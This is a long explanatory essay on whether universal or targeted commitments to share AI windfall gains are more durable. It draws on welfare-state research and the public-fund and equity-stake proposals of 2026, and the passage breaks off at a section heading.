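# Whether commitments to share AI benefits last longer when they are universal or targeted

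## What AI benefit-sharing commitments promise, and what it means for one to survive

An AI benefit-sharing commitment is a promise to share part of the money that artificial intelligence earns with people who do not own the companies that build it. AI developers, politicians and campaigners have proposed many. Some would pay everyone in a country a yearly dividend from a public fund that holds AI shares. Others would help particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Most concern an AI windfall that nobody has yet received, meaning profits or public revenue from AI far above what firms or states normally earn.

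Whether such promises would last is partly an old question about the welfare state. One camp holds that benefits for everyone last longer because the middle class receives them and votes to keep them. Another points to benefits for the poor that have survived repeated attempts to cut them. A third thinks how many people a benefit covers matters less than the kind of claim they hold, since a share certificate or a record of contributions is harder to take away than a payment that depends on each year's budget. Nobody has yet shared out an AI windfall, so the evidence has to come from pensions, family allowances, oil dividends and past company pledges.

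### Why the promise is cheap at first

Suppose a young AI company with no profits promises to give away a tenth of whatever it earns above $100 billion a year. The promise costs nothing at first, and it wins some goodwill, helps with hiring and may make regulators friendlier. Fifteen years later the company earns $300 billion a year, and the promise costs it $20 billion a year. By then the company has long since received the goodwill, and its directors, who may never have met the people who made the promise, have a strong financial reason to reinterpret it, postpone it or drop it.

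Economists call this problem time-inconsistency. A plan that looks best to someone when they make it no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. The founders in the example may have made their promise sincerely, but they would still have had an incentive to break it once the profits came.

The temptation to break a promise to share AI benefits grows with the gains, which is a bigger problem for these promises than for most. They matter most if AI earns enormous sums, which is also when keeping them costs the most. For such a promise to hold, breaking it has to become harder as the gains grow. Courts might enforce it, voters might punish whoever breaks it, or the company might already have handed over the shares.

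Governments have the same problem, because a later legislature can usually change a fund's rules by an ordinary majority. A public fund gives two parties a chance to back out. The companies can do so when the shares or taxes fall due, and the politicians who then control a large sum of money may decide to spend it on something else.

### Universal, targeted and the ground between

A universal benefit goes to every member of a population, or of a broad age group, whatever their income. A targeted benefit goes only to some people, who can be chosen by income, place or a harm such as losing a job. A targeted benefit is means-tested if it depends on the recipient's income or assets, as food stamps do in the United States. Compensation for everyone who loses a job when a plant closes is targeted but not means-tested, because even a manager who owns a house outright receives it.

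A programme's breadth does not determine how much each person gets. A flat-rate benefit is the same sum for everyone, while an earnings-related benefit rises with past earnings or contributions. A public pension can cover nearly the whole workforce and still pay a retired surgeon far more than a retired cleaner. People who talk about a universal AI dividend nearly always mean a flat-rate one, but Social Security, the American public pension and a standard example of a broad programme that has lasted, is earnings-related. It may have lasted partly because it is broad and partly because workers feel they paid for it, and a flat AI dividend would share only the breadth.

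Breadth is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the population being considered. A payment for every child is universal among children but leaves out pensioners without children. A payment for every citizen can leave out millions of taxpaying residents who are not citizens. A dividend for all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would be universal within the country, but someone in Lagos could see it as targeted by place, since it would reach only about 4 per cent of humanity.

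Commitments to share benefits fall on a scale from universal to targeted. The broadest group is everyone alive, followed by the residents of one country, its citizens, an age group within it, people who have suffered a particular harm, and people who can show that they are poor. A government can also make a benefit more targeted without changing the eligibility rules, by paying everyone and then recovering the money from better-off people through taxes, which is known as a clawback.

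### Four tests of survival

"Is it still there?" is too weak a question to ask of a promise. A commitment survives if it passes four tests:

1. **Existence.** The promise still stands, in law or in the company's binding policy.
2. **Coverage.** It still reaches the same people. What counts is take-up, the share of eligible people who actually receive the benefit, as well as the wording of the rules.
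3. **Value.** The benefit has kept its worth. For a promise to share gains, that means keeping up with the gains as well as with prices.
4. **Conditions.** Nobody has attached harsher terms, such as a work requirement or a form that claimants must file every three months.

Welfare state researchers call it retrenchment when a government cuts a benefit openly, narrows who qualifies for it or lets its value erode.

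A hypothetical case shows why the third test should be separate. A country starts paying every resident $1,000 a year from a public AI fund, which initially takes half of the fund's earnings. The law fixes the sum in dollars and does not adjust it for inflation. Over the next 20 years, prices rise by 4 per cent a year and the fund's earnings by 8 per cent, while the population stays constant. The payment still exists, everyone still gets it and nobody has to do anything new to claim it. But the $1,000 now buys what $456 bought at the start, and the public's share of the fund's earnings has fallen from 50 per cent to about 11. Anyone who measured survival by counting repeals would still consider the programme a success, because no politician ever voted for a cut.

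The tests can also conflict. A government short of money might drop the richest fifth of recipients so it can keep paying everyone else the full amount, which passes the test of value but fails the test of coverage. There is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, so a claim that one type of programme "lasts longer" means little unless the person making it says which test they used.

The value test needs a starting figure, which vague promises lack. If a company or a minister promises "a share" without saying how large, nobody can later show that the share has shrunk.

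### Two ways a commitment fails

In the first kind of failure, the giver reneges. A company rewrites its charter, or a government diverts money from the fund or repeals the law. An identifiable person or body makes the decision, usually on a known date, and opponents can try to block it or sue over it. The protections against this are legal and financial, such as contracts, trustees whom politicians cannot easily dismiss, and shares that have already been transferred.

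The second kind begins when a commitment loses its supporting coalition, the voters, organisations and officials who would accept political damage to defend it. This can happen while the promise is still formally in force. A hypothetical fund for call-centre workers who lost their jobs to AI shows how. Ten years on, most of the workers have found other work or retired, their union has merged with a larger one that has other priorities, and the official who championed the scheme has moved to another department. Hardly anyone objects when the finance ministry proposes to freeze the payments.

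Both failures leave people with less money, but they need different remedies. Better legal drafting does little for a scheme that has lost its supporters, and a large and loyal public may be helpless if a company has moved its profits out of reach. The dispute over universal and targeted benefits is mainly about the second failure, the loss of support. It concerns which kind of promise keeps more defenders, and for longer. The breadth of a promise does less to explain whether the giver pays at all, except to the extent that the giver fears those defenders.

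### The public proposals of 2026

Governments offered little in 2025. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on sharing AI's gains, wrote in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, the launch notice for its catalogue of policy ideas, that governments had no plan for large-scale job loss. In 2026 four proposals for public ownership or public funds drew attention, three American and one British. All four lean towards universal rather than targeted benefits. They differ much more in who would pay and whether the payer would have a choice.

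**OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund.** A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns pay for dividends or public services. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed one that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. According to the passage quoted by the magazine editor Nathan Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt the technology, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". This wording does not guarantee direct payments. The proposal also leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's money would come from.

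Gardels notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a more specific proposal elsewhere, an annual tax of 2.5 per cent of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. A fund that kept every share it received from such a tax would own more than a fifth of each company within ten years. The April document contains no such commitment, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces it, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The company's immediate commitments were much smaller. It undertook to collect feedback, hold discussions in Washington, and offer research grants of up to $100,000 along with up to $1 million in credits for using its models. There is not yet a commitment on the fund to which the four tests could be applied.

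**A government stake in AI companies.** On 5 June President Trump told reporters that the US government might take stakes in firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. In this version, companies would donate shares voluntarily, and industry sources put the likely gift at between 1 and 5 per cent, Fortune (2026) reported that month. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) reports that by early July the figure under discussion for OpenAI was 5 per cent, though a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary. OpenAI wanted the other AI labs to give similar stakes. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the conversations in June, according to TechSpot. The government had recently acquired a stake in a chip company, taking 9.9 per cent of Intel in August 2025 by converting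 grants into shares, according to Tom's Hardware.

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion, as much as Altman's own proposed tax would collect from the company in two years. Divided among the whole US population, the stake would provide a single payment of about $147 each. If a fund instead held the shares and paid out 5 per cent of their value each year, each person would get roughly $7 a year. The stake would have to grow enormously, or many more companies would have to join, before anyone would organise to defend the benefit.

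How many people this proposal would benefit also depends on where the shares would go, which the administration had not decided. Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children. A fund could benefit everyone, whereas the accounts would exclude nearly all adults but give each child shares in their own name.

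Legal authority is also a problem. According to Fortune, the administration would probably need Congress to authorise it to hold the shares. Trump had already ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. But Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. DeHaven also objects that a government which owns part of an AI company cannot regulate it neutrally (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Axios similarly notes that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. That interest might also make the government keen to defend the stake's value, which would reassure recipients but not people worried about safety.

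Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the **American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act** on 18 June. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, which would create a fund worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, and a 5 per cent annual dividend that could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of 340 million people.

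The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, as Sanders filed it in the U.S. Senate, would tax companies by diluting their existing shareholders. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. If the company issued more shares later, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. The tax would apply to firms that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics.

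The payout is much less certain than the press release suggests. The bill "authorizes" Congress to draw 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, but Congress would have to pass a further law before any money moved. That law would also divide the money between cash payments and spending on health care, education, housing or the environment. The payout clause does not mention $1,000, and a future Congress could pay that amount, $50 or nothing without amending the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of Congress, states that the fund "will directly pay out to the public" as it grows, which the bill does not guarantee.

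Two more clauses matter for the value test. No payout may require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends or from sales that the fund's managers chose to make. The 5 per cent is also based on the average market value over a single year, so a crash in AI shares would shrink the available sum almost at once. Because the fund would own half the shares, it would take half the loss if their value fell, though Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear the losses. The Treasury would not owe anyone money, but less would be available for payments.

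Sanders drafted stronger protection for the fund's shares than for the payments. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares, and the president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nobody could use the fund to bail out a failing AI company. These provisions would not require Congress to make the payments.

The bill would also provoke determined opposition. Leddy reports that DeHaven contrasts it with the funds in Norway and Alaska, which hold revenue from resources that those governments already owned or controlled. Sanders would take half of something that private investors own now, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law's constitutionality. The bill's justification is that AI gets its value from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public has a prior claim,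 but that argument is weaker in court than existing legal ownership of a resource.

**A National AI Dividend Fund for Britain.** Liam Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) proposes a permanent public wealth fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help create private value. Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, would build it by expanding the UK Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million venture fund that the government launched in 2026. His case starts with the wait for electricity. By July, 315 more data-centre projects had applied to connect to the British grid, and Microsoft has been offered connection dates as late as 2033. The state can speed up these connections, and Byrne wants the public to get something back when it does.

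Of the four, this one deals most directly with time-inconsistency. A company that needs a grid connection has a reason to agree to terms now, and if the state takes its share as part of the deal, the state doesn't have to rely on anyone's generosity once the profits arrive. But the amount it could raise is limited, because the public's claim would cover only the projects that the state had helped, and Britain would have little power to claim AI profits that companies earn elsewhere.

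| Proposal | Place on the scale | What people would get | Who would give, and on what terms | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Universal among US citizens | Possible cash from the fund's returns; no stated sum | Left for companies and policymakers to settle | Discussion proposal; grant applications under review in June 2026 |
| Government stake in AI firms | Undecided: all Americans, or mainly children | Shares or a claim on a fund; no stated sum | AI companies, by voluntary gift of perhaps 1–5% of their shares | Very preliminary talks in July 2026 |
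| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Universal among US residents | Cash and public services; "more than $1,000" is the sponsor's estimate | The largest AI companies, by a compulsory transfer of 50% of their shares | With the Senate Finance Committee in August 2026 |
| National AI Dividend Fund | National, through a British public fund | A public share in the gains from AI projects | Companies that benefit from public assets, as part of the bargain | One MP's proposal, August 2026 |

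There is little public information on any of the four after August, so their status in December 2026 is less certain than it was that summer. The White House had released no details of its talks as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sanders's bill had a single sponsor and had not moved since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day it was introduced, as BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, showed in mid-August. The Next Web reported in June that most observers thought it unlikely to pass. Unless it is enacted first, the bill will lapse when the current two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it.

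## The case that universal commitments last longer

The best-known statement of the universal case comes from a 1971 debate between Wilbur Cohen and Milton Friedman about Social Security, the American public pension programme, described in the Manhattan Institute's *Why Is Social Security Regressive?*. Cohen, a former Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, defended the programme. Friedman, an economist, wanted to wind it up and thought any public payment should be means-tested. The American Enterprise Institute published the debate as *Social security* (1972).

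Bet On It's *Means-Testing Social Security* quotes Friedman's complaint that Social Security "combines a highly regressive tax with largely indiscriminate benefits". He thought the program probably moved money from poorer people to richer ones. He considered ordinary welfare a mess, but thought its money at least went mainly to people poorer than the taxpayers who funded it.

Cohen answered that "a program for the poor will most likely be a poor program," according to extracts published on Econlib (2016) by the economist Bryan Caplan, a critic. He conceded that Friedman was probably right that middle-income people came out ahead, but counted this as a strength because most Americans were middle-income, and a pension that appealed to them was politically safe. The Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s, could not get funding from Congress,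 he said, because it offered middle-income people nothing.

Friedman replied that people in their position should try to lead the public rather than speculate about what it would do without leadership. That may be good advice for passing a law, but it is less useful for a promise that has to outlive the people who made it.

Cohen's slogan does not hold in every case. Caplan points out in *The Great Means-Testing Debate*, on Bet On It, that the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year on means-tested programmes. The defensible version is that programmes for the poor tend to be smaller and weaker than they would have been if they had covered more people. Cohen gave a reason for this tendency but very little evidence.

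### From a middle-class stake to a larger budget

In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), the Swedish scholars Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme developed the slogan into a causal argument. Their paradox is that countries that target benefits most narrowly at the poor reduce poverty and inequality less than countries with broader benefits.

The first premise is that middle earners' interests depend on whether a programme covers them. When only poor people qualify, middle earners pay for a benefit they don't expect to receive, so they have the same reason as the rich to keep it small. A programme that also covers middle earners gives them a reason to side with lower-paid workers.

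Korpi and Palme then argue that people support programmes they have a stake in, so a programme that benefits more people has wider public support. This does not necessarily follow, because a middle earner could take the benefit for granted and still vote for a tax cut.

The third premise is that political support increases a programme's funding. In a democracy, no government can keep social spending high for long against the wishes of the middle class, so broad programmes should end up with bigger budgets.

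The last premise is arithmetic. If a targeted programme sends 80 per cent of its money to the poorest third of the population and a universal one sends them a third, the universal programme gives them more as long as its budget is over 2.4 times as large. With budgets of 5 and 15, for example, the poorest third would get 4 from the targeted programme and 5 from the universal one.

Korpi and Palme also describe an effect on private pensions. If the public pension is generous enough for well-paid people, they have less reason to buy private pensions, which are even more unequal than public ones. In their data, the countries with the most universal pension systems had the most unequal public pensions, but more equal incomes among pensioners as a whole.

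Most of Korpi and Palme's evidence came from household surveys in 11 rich democracies around 1985. Countries with larger social budgets redistributed much more. Countries that relied more on targeting redistributed less, though that link was weaker. Korpi and Palme had no suitable data for the first two premises, on class alliances and public support, so they did not test the political half of the argument. Their sample of countries was also small. Later work, including *For the Poor, but Not Only the Poor* by Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist, found only a very weak overall relationship between targeting and redistribution.

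Marx and colleagues correct how people cite Korpi and Palme's 1998 argument. Korpi and Palme claimed that heavy targeting leads to weak redistribution, but not that every further step towards universality increases redistribution.

They also did not measure how long the budgets lasted. A country can have a large budget in 1985 and cut it in 1995. A large budget suggests a lasting one only if the coalition that won the money stays around to defend it.

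### Why a flat AI dividend is a different model

Korpi and Palme sorted welfare states into five types, mainly by how they ran pensions and sickness insurance.

| Type | Who qualifies | What they get | Examples around 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | People who pass a means test | A low minimum | Australia |
| Voluntary, state-subsidised | People who join a mutual society or similar fund | Whatever the fund provides | No country's main system by then |
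| Corporatist | Workers, in separate schemes by occupation | Earnings-related benefits | Germany, France, Italy |
| Basic security | Everyone, or everyone who has contributed | Flat-rate benefits, or earnings-related ones with a low ceiling | Britain, Canada, United States |
| Encompassing | Everyone | A basic benefit for all, plus earnings-related benefits for workers | Sweden, Norway, Finland |

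The encompassing type, which combined universal coverage with earnings-related benefits, did best. The basic benefit protects people who have never had a steady job. Well-paid workers have reason to defend the earnings-related part, because losing it would substantially lower their living standards.

A flat AI dividend belongs in the basic security row. A dividend of $1,000, about what Senator Sanders's office estimates for its proposed fund, would add 4 per cent to the income of a cleaner earning $25,000 a year and 0.7 per cent to that of an engineer earning $150,000. A pension worth half of past earnings would pay them $12,500 and $75,000. The engineer might not notice losing the dividend but would notice losing the pension.

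Korpi and Palme warned against aiming benefits at the poor, but they also warned against relying on equal payments to everyone, because flat payments leave better-off people to make their own arrangements. Campaigners who cite the paradox of redistribution in favour of a flat dividend use only the half of the model that deals with coverage.

An AI programme closer to the encompassing type would give everyone a basic payment and also insure all workers against losing their jobs to AI, replacing a share of their former pay. It would give engineers far more than cleaners, which might be hard to defend as a way of sharing a common gain. None of the four public proposals of 2026 works this way.

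### How a programme can create its own defenders

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way an existing programme changes the interests and political activity of the people it affects. This is the part of the case for universal commitments that deals most directly with how long they last. If the theory is right, a programme can create its own defenders, so it doesn't need to have them at the start.

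Andrea Campbell, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew the leading example from Social Security. Older Americans were once the least politically active age group. The programme, which Congress created in 1935, at first paid modest pensions to a fraction of retired people. By the 1970s it reached nearly everyone over retirement age, and its payments rose with prices. By the early 1980s, older people were more likely than younger ones to vote, give money to campaigns and contact officials.

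Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* describes three ways the programme increased political participation. A steady pension gave older people money and free time. It also visibly tied their welfare to government decisions, so they paid attention to politics. Finally, it gave "senior citizens" something in common, making them a group that parties and organisations such as AARP, the large lobby for older Americans, could mobilise.

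In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut Social Security benefits for people who retired early and to delay increases for inflation. Older people sent Congress a great many letters in protest, and the proposals soon failed. Older people fought again two decades later, when President George W. Bush wanted to move part of the program into private accounts.

Other things also changed for older people over those decades, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the pension made them politically active. Differences among older people provide better evidence. Campbell (2002) examined these with survey data in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*. Richer people normally take more part in politics, and older Americans follow that pattern on most issues, but on Social Security it reverses. A 1990 survey asked recipients whether they had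 ever complained to an elected official about their payments, voted with Social Security in mind or given money to a campaign because of it. Poorer recipients were more active than rich ones, and the difference was clearest for letters, which are usually about one subject.

Older people's dependence on Social Security is a likely reason. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older people got over 80 per cent of their income from the programme, compared with 18 per cent for the richest fifth. In a 1981 poll, 81 per cent of people aged 65 and over also said they followed news about it closely, the highest figure for any age group on any topic in the survey.

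Campbell's finding supports Cohen's conclusion more than Cohen's reasoning. Cohen expected the middle class to protect the pension and the poor to benefit from that protection, but Campbell found that the poor did much of the work of protecting it. A universal programme may therefore last partly because poorer people can defend their own benefit without embarrassment. However, Campbell attributes the lack of stigma to recipients having paid in, which would not be true of an AI dividend.

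The American cash benefit for poor families with children, commonly called welfare, is a contrasting case. *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (Campbell, 2012), drawing on research by Joe Soss, reports that caseworkers controlled payments in ways that could seem arbitrary, and that recipients came to distrust government in general. Recipients took even less part in politics than their low incomes would predict, so a programme like this makes the people who would have to defend it less likely to do so.

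The two differ in more than breadth, however. Social Security is also larger and more predictable, and recipients don't have to persuade a caseworker. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, went to a limited group but still made its users more active citizens, because they gained an education and felt they owed something in return. Campbell also cites research showing that the 1996 welfare reform did not improve public opinion of the programme, even though it added work requirements and time limits that the public wanted. So there is stronger evidence that programmes change how their recipients behave than that they change other people's opinions.

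These mechanisms would give an AI dividend of $1,000 a year some advantages. People would see the money arrive and know where it came from, and no official would judge them. But it would buy very little free time, and even someone living on $12,000 a year would get only about 8 per cent of their income from it. A dividend for everyone also wouldn't mark out a group the way a pension marks out the retired. If people write letters because they depend on a benefit, the dividend would have few determined defenders until it was many times larger.

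### A vote on taxes

Voters can protect a programme they gain from, even if they never write a letter. *More for the Poor Is Less for the Poor* (Gelbach and Pritchett, 1997) begins with a puzzle from the American budget fight of 1995–96. Charles Rangel, the Democrat who represented Harlem, opposed means-testing Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, while Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted the rich to get less. Gelbach and Pritchett asked what Rangel might know that standard economic models left out. Their answer was that the size of the budget depends on who benefits.

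In a simple illustration with invented figures, a country has three groups of equal size, whose members earn 10, 30 and 80, so the average is 40. Everyone pays tax at the same rate, *t*, and each person has one vote. Taxation wastes some money, and more of it as the rate rises, so revenue per head after this waste is 40(*t* − *t*²/2).

If the government pays everyone an equal share, a member of the middle group ends up with

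30(1 − *t*) + 40(*t* − *t*²/2) = 30 + 10*t* − 20*t*².

This is highest at *t* = 25 per cent. The poor prefer a rate of 75 per cent and the rich prefer zero. The middle group decides the result, because the poor will side with it against any lower rate and the rich will side with it against any higher one.

At 25 per cent, each person receives 8.75. The poor pay 2.50 in tax, so they gain 6.25. The middle group pays 7.50 and gains 1.25, while the rich pay 20 and lose 11.25.

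Suppose instead that only the poor receive the payment. If the tax rate stayed at 25 per cent, each poor person would receive 26.25 and gain 23.75, almost four times as much as before. But the middle group would pay 7.50 and receive nothing, so it would vote with the rich for a rate of zero, and the poor would gain nothing.

Partial targeting also leaves the poor with less than the minister would expect. If the law reserves a tenth of the revenue for them and shares out the rest equally, the middle group votes for a tax rate of about 17 per cent, and the gain to each poor person falls to 5.67. Once the reserved share reaches a quarter, the middle group votes for no tax at all. A very small reserved share, around 2 per cent, raises each poor person's gain by about 0.02, because it lowers the tax they pay.

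In the full model, members of the middle group might lose their jobs and need the targeted benefit themselves, or they might care about the poor. So they still vote for some tax even when all the money goes to people without recorded earnings. Gelbach and Pritchett treat this vote as buying insurance. Targeting makes the insurance more expensive because middle earners who keep their jobs no longer get any of their tax back. The group therefore buys less of it. Each increase in targeting reduces the total paid to a poor person and leaves the rich with more.

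The result rests on some strong assumptions. No group can win alone, the rich never want a higher tax than the middle group does, and nobody works less because taxes have gone up. When Gelbach and Pritchett published the model in a journal in 2002, they put the title as a question, *Is More for the Poor Less for the Poor?*

In the simple version of the model, support for a universal benefit would grow with the gains from AI. This is encouraging because the temptation to break the promise would grow with them too. The middle group's preferred tax rate is one minus the ratio of its income to the average, so an income of 30 and an average of 40 gave 25 per cent. If AI raises the rich group's income from 80 to 200 and other incomes stay the same, the average rises to 80 and the middle group's preferred rate rises to 62.5 per cent. But the model assumes the rich have one vote each and leaves out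 any influence they could buy with the extra 120.

### When the money comes from outside

If a public fund receives shares or profits from AI companies, most voters give up little to support the payments, though they may give up something, since many people own shares through their pensions. Even if all the money went to the poor, the middle group in the illustration would no longer have a reason to shrink the fund, but it would have a reason to redirect the money to itself.

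Say the fund brings in 27 a year for every three people, one from each group. Voters could choose among many uses for it, including these five.

| Use of the 27 | Poor | Middle | Rich |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal dividend | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Payment to the poor only | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax cut in proportion to income | 2.25 | 6.75 | 18 |
| Dividend with an income cap | 13.50 | 13.50 | 0 |
| Dividend that excludes the poor | 0 | 13.50 | 13.50 |

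Universality still helps in some of these votes. The equal dividend beats the proportional tax cut by two groups to one, because the poor and the middle both do better with the dividend of 9. The payment to the poor loses to the same tax cut, because it gives the middle and the rich nothing and the tax cut gives them something. A politician who wanted to turn the fund into a tax cut would therefore find the targeted scheme easier to defeat.

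However, the equal dividend loses to both of the last two options. The poor and the middle could vote for an income cap and share the rich group's 9 between them. The middle and the rich could instead exclude the poor, perhaps by limiting the dividend to people who paid income tax the year before. Either change gives each group in the winning pair an extra 4.50.

Those divisions are no safer. If the poor and the middle have 13.50 each, the rich can offer the middle group 18 and keep 9, and both will vote for the change. The poor, who now have nothing, can then offer the rich an even split of 13.50 each. This can go on for ever. No division of a fixed sum is safe under majority rule, including an equal split, because some group always has something that the other two can vote to take and share.

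The tax example looked more stable because its voters could choose only the rate, while the rule for dividing the money stayed fixed. In Gelbach and Pritchett's model, too, a policymaker chooses the division before the public votes on the tax. Real legislatures can change both the rate and the division. Congress would decide the division under Sanders's bill, and Alaska's legislature makes a similar choice about its oil money every year.

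In practice, voters don't rearrange everything at every election, because changing a law takes effort, many people think equal shares are fair, and anyone who votes to exclude one group may worry about being excluded next. That worry is an argument for universal sharing even when the benefit is a windfall. Someone who expects to be in the winning pair two years out of three, receiving 13.50 each time, will average 9 a year, the same as under the equal dividend, but will get nothing in the third year. People who dislike that risk should prefer a rule that guarantees equal shares. They would need to make the rule binding before the first payment, because afterwards any two groups could gain 4.50 each by breaking it.

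## The case that targeted commitments last at least as well

If a majority can vote to overturn even an equal split of a windfall, paying everyone may protect a dividend less than its supporters expect. A City Journal essay against middle-class entitlements argues that government spending "tends to stick where it hits", so any benefit is hard to cut once people, rich or poor, receive it. A government that believes this has little reason to pay people who don't need the money.

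In *Targeting vs. Universalism, and Other Factors That Affect Social Programs’ Political Strength* (2022), Robert Greenstein, who founded a Washington research group on budgets and poverty, examined 40 years of US federal spending. He found that means-tested programmes grew faster than universal ones, though the differences within each group were larger than the difference between them. Greenstein accepts that universality brings some political advantages, but thinks targeted programmes can have others.

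### What a narrower payment costs

The simplest of these reasons is cost. If fewer people shared the 5 per cent annual payout that the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes, each would get more, or a smaller fund could pay each the same amount as a universal payout would.

| Who gets paid | People | Each person's share of $350 billion | Fund needed to pay them $1,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
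| Everyone | 340 million | $1,029 | $6.8 trillion |
| Poorest three-fifths | 204 million | $1,716 | $4.1 trillion |
| Poorest fifth | 68 million | $5,147 | $1.4 trillion |

The narrowest payment would add 43 per cent to the income of someone living on $12,000 a year, compared with about 9 per cent from the equal dividend. It would have a fifth as many recipients, but if people defend a benefit because they depend on it, as Campbell found with Social Security, each would have far more reason to defend it.

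The last column is relevant to the test of value. If AI shares crashed and the fund lost four-fifths of its value, it could still pay $1,000 to everyone in the poorest fifth. A universal payment of $1,000 would become hard to fund almost as soon as prices began to fall.

But a targeted scheme can't be both generous and cheap. Paying $5,147 each to the poorest fifth costs the same $350 billion as paying everyone, so a politician looking for savings would save just as much by cutting it. Paying them $1,000 each costs only $68 billion, which leaves Congress $282 billion to spend on something else.

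Greenstein's evidence on cost is also mostly about expanding programmes rather than keeping them. The Build Back Better bill that the House of Representatives passed in November 2021 included more money for two targeted health programmes but left out dental and vision care for everyone on Medicare, mainly because of its cost. City Journal describes a case more relevant to whether programmes last. Schools stopped means-testing free lunches, their budgets did not rise in proportion, and the food got worse.

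Universalists reply that the headline cost is misleading, because a government could pay everyone $1,000 and recover the money from the richest four-fifths through taxes, for the same net cost of $68 billion. The economics are sound, but legislators would have to vote for $340 billion of spending and $272 billion of taxes, and their opponents would campaign against both.

### Why pay the rich?

An equal dividend would send $70 billion a year to the richest fifth of Americans. Anyone who wanted that money for another purpose could propose to stop paying billionaires, which would be awkward to argue against. City Journal already makes this complaint about Social Security, noting that the poorest fifth of older people get only 8 per cent of the benefits in any year.

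Universalists answer that owners don't have to prove need. If AI was built from everyone's knowledge, a billionaire has the same claim to a share as anyone else, and the tax system can deal with the billionaire's wealth separately. That idea has some appeal, but in an international survey for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 55 per cent of respondents would give more to a smaller group of people in need when money is short.

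Universal and targeted programmes in America have become more alike. Congress has made affluent pensioners pay most of the cost of their Medicare cover for doctors' bills, and it taxes part of Social Security benefits. Means-tested programmes have expanded to include people with higher incomes. At the start of 2020, a family of four in the median state could earn $66,810 and still get public health insurance for its children. Greenstein found that nearly all the targeted programmes that expanded strongly now include people well above the poverty line, while cash welfare, which goes only to the very poor, shrank.

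The better case for targeting is therefore for leaving out the rich. Paying only the poorest three-fifths would give a majority of people two-thirds more than an equal dividend would. It also resembles the income cap that beat equal shares in a majority vote in the three-group illustration. Korpi and Palme's argument about middle-class support doesn't rule out this approach, because much of the middle class would still receive payments.

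Unlike a rule that pays everyone, a targeted commitment has the weakness that later governments can adjust its income limit. A finance minister can freeze the limit while wages rise, so that each year a few more people earn too much to qualify.

### Defenders who are not poor

A programme for poor people can still have powerful supporters. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays hospitals and the insurance companies that manage its plans. State governments also depend on it, because the federal government covers at least half of their Medicaid costs. Hospitals, insurers and states all stand to lose money if Congress cuts the programme.

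Food stamps gained political allies because they happen to be in the same bill as farm subsidies. The agriculture committees in Congress write this farm bill every four or five years. As the number of farmers fell, farm-state legislators could no longer pass it without votes from city legislators, who cared mainly about food stamps. Each side therefore had a reason to vote for the other's programme.

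Greenstein says such allies partly explain why these programmes fared differently. In 1996 Congress replaced the guarantee of cash welfare with fixed grants to the states, but repeated Republican efforts to do the same to Medicaid and food stamps failed.

Universalists can answer that these allies are defending their own income. Congress cut both programmes in its 2025 budget law, which also raised farm subsidies, so farm-state legislators got the subsidies without making a deal with urban legislators. The same law set up a $50 billion rural health fund, which offset some of the harm to rural hospitals but did not restore anyone's insurance.

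The argument about allies also applies poorly to cash payments. Greenstein says that cash programmes cannot build this kind of constituency, because recipients can spend the money anywhere and no industry relies on it. An AI fund that paid for retraining would gain the support of colleges, and one that gave people credits for using AI models would gain the support of AI companies. But colleges would have reason to defend the courses even if few graduates found work.

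### Insurance that voters expect to need

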